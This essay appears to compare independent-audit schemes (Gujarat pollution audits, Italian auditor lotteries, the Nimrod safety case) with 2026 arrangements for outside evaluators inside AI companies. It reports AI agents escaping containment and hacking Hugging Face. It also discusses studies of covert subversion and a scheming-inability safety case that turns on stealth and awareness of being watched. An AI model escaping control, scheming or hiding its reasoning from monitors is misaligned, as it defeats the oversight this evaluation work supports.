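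The rechecks did not show this cluster, so honest compliance could not have been its main cause. They also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor trying only to please the client would have had no reason to hide a very clean result, so some auditors were probably writing down plausible numbers without measuring.

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings in the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%, but auditors still reported 39% of plants as just under the particle limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

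Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining that system.

Higher pay alone can't explain the improvement either. Under the new system, auditors earned about 21,000 rupees more per audit, but taking and analysing the samples cost about 26,000 more. On average, an auditor who cared only about the profit on one audit would have kept the extra money and still skipped the measurements.

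#### What the plants did

About six months after the last audit visit, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Accurate reports therefore gave the dirtiest plants a strong reason to clean up and the others a much weaker one.

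The size of the reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants in the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. The researchers think the extreme readings are genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

The researchers also tested a simpler remedy, more government inspections. In a report to their funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), they found that doubling inspections from two to four a year led to more citations but no significant fall in pollution. This is only weak evidence that extra inspections don't reduce pollution, because the analysis was preliminary and its best estimate was a fall of 0.1 standard deviations, about half the effect of the new audit system.

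#### What the experiment cannot show

The four reforms were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Two comparisons hint that checking for accuracy mattered. Reported pollution in the new system jumped when auditors' pay was tied to accuracy, and auditors in the old system became more accurate after someone rechecked one of their plants. But the researchers randomised neither comparison. They also expect the reforms to depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditor, for instance, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the rechecks.

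The experiment also relied on being able to measure pollution again. A second engineer can sample the same chimney ten days later, but nobody can measure a core damage frequency. A second analyst can only produce another estimate, and two analysts who rely on the same wrong assumption will agree. If both had used Boeing's four-second reaction time, they would have earned a bonus for matching the recheck, and an analyst who noticed the mistake would have lost it.

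Randomly rechecking assessors' work and paying them for accuracy should work much better for inputs that someone can measure again, such as pilots' reaction times or an AI model's test scores, than for the final risk estimate.

Finally, many of the Gujarat auditors reported numbers they must have known were false, while drift can happen without anyone making a false statement. The threat of a recheck gives a dishonest auditor a reason to change, but it may not worry an analyst who sincerely believes a favourable assumption. Random assignment should help in both cases, because it stops companies from picking the most optimistic analysts.

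### Italy's lottery for auditors

A later reform in Italy changed how auditors were chosen, without adding Gujarat's rechecks or pay for accuracy. Italian municipalities must have professional auditors, who serve three-year terms, review the accounts and advise on the budget. Mayors used to choose them, but a law of August 2011 introduced a random draw, which took effect in each municipality when the current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared municipalities that had switched with those that had not yet done so.

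Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the municipality they audited, and 57% got a second term. Both figures then fell to 1% or less. Municipal budget surpluses rose by 8% and debt repayments by 9%. Revenue from the local property tax rose by more than 20%, mainly because municipalities taxed property that had previously escaped it, not because they raised rates.

The effect was stronger where the outgoing auditor was in a first term and could still hope to be reappointed. It was also concentrated in places where the new auditor lived at least an hour away. Both results suggest that the old auditors had been too close to the mayors.

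The study shows that mayors managed municipal finances differently under auditors they had not chosen. It didn't measure the accuracy of the auditors' reports, so it can't show whether those auditors made fewer mistakes. The reform also ended reappointment, so the study can't fully separate the effect of who chose the auditor from the effect of the auditor's hope of being reappointed.

In December 2019, large municipalities regained the right to appoint the head of the committee that audits them. They evidently valued the power to choose, although they may also have wanted someone who knew local conditions.

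### The Nimrod safety case

The loss of a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft in 2006 is a harder case, because the safety assessment had an outside adviser that the contractor did not control. The aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel, most likely from an overflow during air-to-air refuelling, had ignited on a hot duct.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

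Three organisations worked on the safety case between 2001 and 2005. The contractor, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard from the duct. At the 2004 handover meetings, it deliberately withheld the number of unresolved hazards. QinetiQ approved BAE's work without reading any of its reports. The ministry's team also failed to read them carefully, and later classed the fire risk as "Tolerable".

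QinetiQ was better placed than an ordinary Gujarat auditor, because its customer was the ministry and not the company whose work it was reviewing. The main safeguard missing was a check that QinetiQ had done its job. The ministry's team failed to properly appoint an Independent Safety Advisor to audit the safety case. Such an auditor could have asked for QinetiQ's comments on BAE's reports, or counted the hazards that were still open, without understanding fuel systems.

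QinetiQ also never clarified its role, so the ministry had no agreed list of checks to compare the company's work against.

Shared business may also have contributed, but the evidence for this is weaker. QinetiQ once belonged to the ministry, and ITPro's *Qinetiq deal cost taxpayers £100 million* reports that a parliamentary committee criticised the company's position as the ministry's trusted adviser after privatisation. The criticism doesn't show that QinetiQ softened its advice to keep the ministry's business.

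The review describes a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. An adviser with no financial ties could have believed this too. The 30-year record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the permanent refuelling system dated only from about 1989. In November 2004 a duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, which the review says should have been a "wake up call".

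Haddon-Cave criticised the ministry's team for having "outsourced its thinking". He recommended bringing safety cases in-house, under the control of a new, independent airworthiness authority, rather than simply using a more independent adviser. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including the new authority, according to his statement *Nimrod Review* (2009).

Outside auditors also checked the authority in 2012 and 2014, and the second audit examined how it had responded to the first (*MAA External Audit Panel report 2014 (MEAP 14)*). QinetiQ had asked a retired judge, Sir Robert Nelson, to examine its failings and the independence of its safety work, and it created the post of Group Safety Director on his recommendation (GovConWire, 2010).

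### What independence costs

The people who know a system best have usually worked on it, and a company may speak more openly to a reviewer it trusts. An assessor chosen at random has neither that knowledge nor that trust. If the FAA had sent a randomly chosen engineer to Boeing, that engineer might have needed months to learn how MCAS worked.

The Italian evidence on this is mixed. In another version of her study, Vannutelli found that the reform worked better when the auditors had more expertise, and she suggests there may be a trade-off between bias and information. But among small municipalities, most of the improvement came from those that drew an auditor new to municipal work. These newcomers were unfamiliar with municipalities but had about as much general accounting experience as the established auditors.

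General skill may be less useful for assessing a new technology than for auditing the books of an unfamiliar town. Engineers have no training comparable to an accountant's that would prepare them to assess a flight-control function only its manufacturer has studied.

Longer assignments can reduce the share of time that assessors spend learning a system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they must spend time learning a client's books. If an assessor needs six months to understand a system, half of a one-year assignment is left for useful work, compared with five-sixths of a three-year assignment. An AI model may be out of date before a three-year assignment ends, but what the assessor has learned about the company's methods, records and staff should stay useful for longer.

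Another option is a resident reviewer, who works at the company's site but for someone else. The NRC's resident inspectors do this at nuclear plants, and embedded evaluators have a similar role as outside assessors inside AI companies. A resident reviewer sees how people actually work and can ask questions every day.

But daily contact can make a reviewer sympathetic to the company. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Italian reform is evidence against the strongest form of this claim. Randomly assigned auditors still advised municipalities closely for three years, yet finances improved at once and the improvement lasted the whole term. Close contact seems to do less harm when the client can neither choose nor reappoint the auditor.

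A regulator or assessor can also employ technical staff who have no part in winning business or meeting deadlines. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang (2011), who studied one credit rating agency and found that its internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side. Both teams had the same employer, so this kind of separation can help even within one organisation. The NRC's risk analysts, who have their own plant models, are even further removed from the company they check.

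Resident reviewers and separate staff both need the company's help. Only Boeing's engineers could fully explain how the low-speed version of MCAS worked. But an outsider could have independently tested the assumption about how quickly airline pilots react to an unexpected failure, using a simulator and pilots Boeing had not chosen.

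## The terms on which outsiders review AI developers

In June 2026, METR could not publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI's communications and legal staff had approved the text. By October, METR had a team working inside Anthropic, which had given up the right to block the team's findings.

Much of the change followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own for long periods, escaped containment and hacked the software company Hugging Face. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge that day, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

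### The arrangements in late 2026

| Outsider | Who selects it | Who pays | Access | Who controls the text | Power to compel a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (Accenture) at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Undecided when announced | Anthropic approves reports from new evaluators | None announced |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, from its own funds | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff | METR, but Anthropic can redact | None |
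| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR takes no money from AI companies | Agreed models, records and staff, different for each | The assessors, after OpenAI redacts | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | The UK government, but companies decide whether to cooperate | The UK government | Early access to some models | The institute, which protects companies' secrets | None |

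In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic gave Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, the broad task of evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses, assessing whether they behave as intended, and testing their safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

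Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from evaluators because they may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The company says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. This exception could become important because a model's architecture partly determines whether people can read its reasoning. METR's team also works separately from the rest of METR, and even colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't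 see the team's work.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The top tier, which includes only METR, adds access like an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

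OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research is to place six people inside the company for four months to study subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

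METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests for gaps. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some findings.

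The UK AI Security Institute has the advantage that no AI company pays it, but it needs cooperation from the companies and, for American models, from the US government. The Trump administration blocked the transfer of US models to the institute, then lifted the block in the autumn, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*.

Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work full-time inside the largest banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices, while METR can only report what it finds. If Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether a model was safe to use, Anthropic's view would prevail.

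### Control over what evaluators publish

In September, Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened, and a week later it announced METR's terms.

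Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, and that it kept a right of approval only with new evaluators, while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

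The companies were worried about trade secrets, because an evaluator who has seen one company's training methods could carry them to a competitor, even without meaning to. The negotiators discussed having company employees observe the evaluators, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Observers would make it harder for staff to speak frankly. The ban on working at two companies at once would most affect a small organisation such as METR, which has agreements with both companies.

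The terms of METR's reviews changed over the year. In June, METR (2026) reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. In September, METR (2026) drafted a summary for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. METR could refuse to sign a misleading text, but readers can't tell which sentences Anthropic had changed. By the November report on Anthropic's research speed, METR could tell readers that the company had made redactions.

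A company's veto over publication can mislead readers even if every published review is accurate. Suppose outsiders complete ten reviews, six of them favourable, and the company blocks three of the four unfavourable ones. Readers then see six favourable reviews out of seven and conclude that the company does well 86% of the time instead of 60%. A right to redact does not have this effect if the assessor can always publish its conclusion.

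Redactions can still leave a report hard to check, as they did in November. Anthropic said in October that it could redact only narrow categories of information defined in advance. But for METR's November assessment, it could redact any non-public information. This broader right may come from an earlier agreement, since METR's work had probably begun before the October announcement; otherwise, the categories are not as narrow as Anthropic described.

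Evaluators may also soften a report without being told to. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face hack. The two organisations changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, no important material was removed, and they stood by the findings. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

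That was a reasonable concern, since a harsh report could mean that nobody investigates the next incident. But if independent evaluators choose the milder of two defensible wordings each time in order to be invited back, their reports will be too mild on average. A legal right of access would remove this motive, as it did for the expert panel that examined Boeing.

### Payment, shared business and size

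Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture on 18 September. On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter about what makes an embedded evaluator independent. Its minimum conditions for evaluators included broad access, control of their own findings and protection from retaliation. More than 200 people had signed it by mid-October.

According to the letter quoted in AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, an evaluator should not belong to frontier AI companies, "have other significant commercial business with them", or accept payment that depends on its findings.

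Accenture does not seem to meet this last condition. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, and about 30,000 Accenture employees were to receive training on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). A damaging report from Faculty, Accenture's subsidiary, could make Accenture's clients less willing to buy services built on Claude. Accenture could then lose money, a risk METR does not face. This doesn't show that Faculty will be lenient, and its chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical".

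Anthropic's direct payment does not break the letter's rules unless it depends on the result. Anthropic says it is paying because the work is urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. A pool would work much like the central fund that paid auditors in Gujarat, although companies could still influence a review by choosing who carries it out.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That addresses concerns about payment, but not about friendship or shared beliefs. Shared beliefs could bias METR in either direction, since its staff might sympathise with Anthropic or be unusually worried about the technology the company builds.

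Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He takes the refusal as a sign of Goodfire's motives, but thinks the work looks much like a contract job for OpenAI.

The evaluators are much smaller than the companies they review. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo will have six inside OpenAI. By comparison, Anthropic plans to move more than 100 employees into alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, on top of the dozens who have already moved, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The Accenture partnership could change this, since each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

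A small team may have to accept less reliable analysis, as happened in the investigation of the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI first offered the three researchers two days on site, but they eventually got six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

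A small team can find serious problems if it knows where to look. But a review by three people over six days is much weaker evidence that nothing else went wrong, because establishing that requires reading nearly everything.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face hack, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

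Korbak said OpenAI had told him it was firing him "because of the way I communicated with METR", but had given him no details and nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his statement. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking trade secrets, which he denied.

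OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote in a statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their public letter. They denied that the three were fired for raising safety concerns and said OpenAI was still committed to embedding outside assessors.

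The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the three researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. An employee who talks to an evaluator every day might share something that he considers part of the job and his employer considers confidential. Outsiders can't judge whether that happened here, or check OpenAI's explanation, because the company has not said publicly what the three shared. Its silence may reflect a normal reluctance to discuss former employees.

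The dispute can affect other employees whichever side is right. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He is a party to the dispute, and his report is second-hand. But an employee who can't tell which conversation led to the dismissals has a good reason to avoid any similar conversation.

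Either explanation would justify a written rule about what employees may tell an evaluator. Such a rule would protect a company's secrets and make it harder to use confidentiality as a pretext. Aviation law now includes part of such a rule, since it prohibits both manufacturers and the FAA from forbidding unit members to talk to FAA staff.

### Whether OpenAI's first phase keeps Altman's promise

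In September, Altman promised "employee-like access". When OpenAI announced its four assessors in November, critics said the terms fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that each assessor had a very narrow scope, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly.

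The published terms for Apollo support much of this criticism. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If another employee approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

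A list of approved employees can unintentionally leave out the people who know about a problem. If 20 of a company's 2,000 employees know about it, and the company approves 30 people without regard to the problem, the chance that at least one of the 20 is on the list is only about 26%. A list of people who work on the topic would do better, but it would still tend to miss problems that the company hasn't recognised as part of the topic.

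Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This keeps rumours out of the report, though it can also let OpenAI keep out an account that is true but embarrassing by declining to confirm it. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data or request redactions just because the information is unfavourable.

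OpenAI answered that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October.

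Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, thinks the programme is valuable and the assessors credible, but that it does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI linked it to the White House accord without mentioning the September promise. Mother Jones goes further and argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the assessors examine. (Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

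The critics are right that the programme falls short of its promise of employee-like access, because reviewers can speak only to approved staff and cannot read Slack. It may still produce good evidence on its narrower questions. To learn whether training rewarded subversion, for example, Apollo mostly needs the training data and the rewards, which OpenAI says it will provide. The restrictions make it harder to find problems that nobody has thought to ask about.

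### Assurance levels

Phrases such as "deep access" and "employee-like access" have no agreed meaning, so companies can use them for very different arrangements. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

AAL-1, the lowest level, is a review of particular systems over a limited time, and the auditor depends heavily on information from the company. At AAL-4, the highest, checking is continuous and should give the right answer even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The higher levels still require technical development.

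Apollo's project looks closest to the bottom of this scale, because it has a fixed length and covers an agreed set of claims and models. METR's team at Anthropic has broader access and can follow the company's work from day to day. But the team couldn't rule out deception, since a company could hide a training run by keeping it off the systems that METR can see. To rule that out, an auditor might need an independent record of what the company's chips were doing.

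A level on the scale would measure how thorough the review was, but a company could advertise a high level as though it showed that the model was safe. Someone would also still need to check the auditor. QinetiQ was in a position to examine the Nimrod safety case thoroughly, but it approved the work without reading the reports.

### What governments require

US companies have mostly made their commitments voluntarily. In late September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. One of its four safety measures encourages each company to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord does not specify how to conduct the reviews, so a company could plausibly claim to have complied by hiring a friendly consultancy for a week. It also has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump has called it "morally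 binding".

State laws are more specific, but they differ in whether they require an audit. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. In California, the 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection against lawsuits. A developer able to choose among several certifying bodies would have had a reason to pick the most lenient. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct.

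Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for serious risks, in addition to the companies' own tests. A company can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe in the relevant respect, or if it has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty. The company picks the evaluator, so the code does not solve the selection problem. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, has said that the AI Act, the law behind the code, is sufficient to manage the risk from AI systems outside human control.

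The value of an audit also depends on what the auditor has to judge. A compliance auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety framework. At Anthropic, this could mean confirming that a risk report appeared within six months and that the right people approved it. The auditor could confirm both without checking whether the report was right that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research. The company could also make the audit easier to pass by weakening its framework.

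An advantage of checking compliance is that two competent auditors should usually agree, whereas they may disagree about a risk estimate, as METR's wide range for the acceleration at Anthropic shows. If a law penalised a company whenever an auditor disputed its estimate, the penalty would therefore depend heavily on which auditor the company got. A less demanding rule could require the auditor to publish its own estimate beside the company's and explain any difference.

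An annual audit also leaves long gaps. Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months, so it would publish two to four between audits. A model released the day after an audit could be in use for almost a year before an auditor examined it.

A lawsuit can sometimes force a company to hand over internal records, which none of the four assessors at OpenAI can do. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face hack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. But courts review harm that has already occurred, and a case may take years.

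In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must be willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. The federal law he proposed on 30 November would require risk assessments for training and internal use as well as for release. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, evaluators with employee-like access would work inside the companies, and the government could block a model under certain conditions. States could set stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they complied with the law.

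This law would provide the power to refuse that the voluntary arrangements lack. Licensing would keep out unqualified testers, but it would not by itself stop companies from choosing the most agreeable licensed tester, as companies still choose among licensed accountants. Amodei also runs Anthropic, which already has embedded evaluators, so the law would be less of a burden for his company than for competitors without them.

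Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, thinks stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable.

Amodei's plan would also legally require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors, which would give evaluators time to examine it. Anthropic intends to try a 14-day wait on its own. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed took 11 weeks, so a comparable review would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one.

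## Adversarial challenge to a safety claim

A 90-day waiting period gives reviewers time to look for mistakes, but it doesn't make anyone look. An adversarial challenge assigns someone to show that a safety claim is wrong, and that person succeeds by finding a flaw. Challengers need data, skill and time, as well as the standing to require an answer from the people who made the claim.

An independent reviewer may never challenge the safety claim. Even one whom the company neither chose nor paid can spend the whole review checking that every document is present and signed. QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case but did not read the reports.

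Testing a model for faults also differs from challenging a safety claim, because testers attack the system rather than the argument that it is safe. Suppose ten testers spend two weeks trying to get a model to explain how to build a weapon, and all of them fail. The developer concludes that criminals will also fail. A challenger could accept the test result but question that conclusion, perhaps by pointing out that thousands of users will have months to try.

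### Risk cases

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson warned that safety cases often leave out an important danger and that the evaluator may not notice. In response, Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a second document, a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous. The two sides would answer each other over several rounds, partly in person, and the evaluator would decide after considering both documents. Regulators could fund the groups that write the risk case so that it gets as much expert effort as the safety case.

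Haddon-Cave had used the same term differently after the Nimrod inquiry. He wanted safety cases to become "risk cases" that concentrate on what could fail. The same people would still write them, though the new focus might change their attitude.

A review of a Google DeepMind safety case gives some idea of what outside experts could produce. DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. According to DeepMind, a model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled people and basic situational awareness, such as knowing when it is being watched, to do this. DeepMind's tests indicated that Gemini lacked them.

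Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They looked for cases of great harm caused without stealth, and found two. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

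Only the CrowdStrike case meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion in losses. Both cases were accidents, so they don't show that a saboteur could have stayed hidden. But DeepMind had claimed that ordinary oversight stops all but the stealthiest people from causing severe harm, and a single bad update that passes a company's checks is good evidence against that claim.

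The team also wrote three short counter-cases against the claims the argument most depended on: that the tests could establish the absence of a dangerous ability, that human oversight would work as well on AI as on employees, and that testing a product is enough without examining the organisation that makes it. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked the relevant stealth on the test tasks, but only weak support to the same claim about actual use.

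DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project and could comment on a draft, but it did not otherwise take part. The review therefore shows that outsiders can find serious objections to a published argument, but not how many of those objections DeepMind could have answered or whether they would have changed a decision. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case when it decided to deploy the model.

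### Objections on the record

In a safety case, a defeater is an objection that could overturn a step in the argument. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want authors to search for defeaters systematically and document both the objections and the answers, much as engineers keep a hazard log. An author can answer a defeater by showing that it is mistaken, or by changing the system or the argument so that it no longer applies. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the example of engineers who cannot trace every requirement back to its source. They could answer this objection with tests that provide other evidence that the requirements have been addressed.

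Under the rules in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a step in the argument counts as unsupported if nobody can settle an objection to it either way. Every claim that rests on that step, up to the main conclusion, then counts as unsupported too. Under these rules, the objection "no study shows that pilots respond within four seconds" would have removed the support for MCAS's "major" classification, and therefore for using a single sensor. Boeing could not have completed the argument until it had found data or changed the design.

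No real argument is free of doubt, so a rule this strict needs an exception. Barrett and colleagues would let some objections stand if someone has assessed the remaining risk, communicated it and accepted it. DeepMind listed several objections to its own argument, which is more than most developers publish, but did not estimate the risks or explain why they were acceptable.

Authors can also fill the record with weak, easily answered objections. A safety case with answers to 50 trivial objections looks more thorough than one with a single serious problem on record. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters. It recommends recording each objection's rationale, assumptions and possible impact, and above all the reason for dismissing it, so that a later reviewer can check whether the dismissal was justified.

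METR kept such a record when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, grading each objection as minor, significant or critical. It then published two versions of the review, one of the original report and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. If METR had published only the second, readers would have found it harder to learn that the original report had miscounted a missing survey answer.

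### One claim and three objections

A developer might support the claim "this model cannot replace an entry-level researcher within three months", which is close to what Anthropic asked its staff about Opus 4.6, in four steps. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. A set of test tasks represents the work of an entry-level researcher.
2. New researchers complete 80% of the tasks, and the model completes 40%.
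3. The model can't do much better than 40% with the tools available today.
4. Improvements over the next three months will not close the gap.

A challenger can attack steps 1, 3 and 4, and say in advance what evidence would settle each objection.

| Objection | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Step 1: the tests are unusually hard, and much of the real job is routine | Draw tasks at random from what new researchers did last quarter. Graders score the work without knowing whether a person or the model did it |
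| Step 3: the developer did not try hard enough to get good results from the model | An outside team gets a month and a fixed budget to build better tools, and both sides agree beforehand what increase would matter |
| Step 4: models improve faster after their first use than the developer assumes | Compare how earlier models scored when employees first used them and three months later |

METR raised a version of the second objection in 2025. It thought Claude Opus 4 might reliably do some hour-long software tasks if an expensive setup ran it, say, 1,000 times and took the most common answer. But it judged that this would not make the model a serious sabotage risk, partly because such a setup would be impractical.

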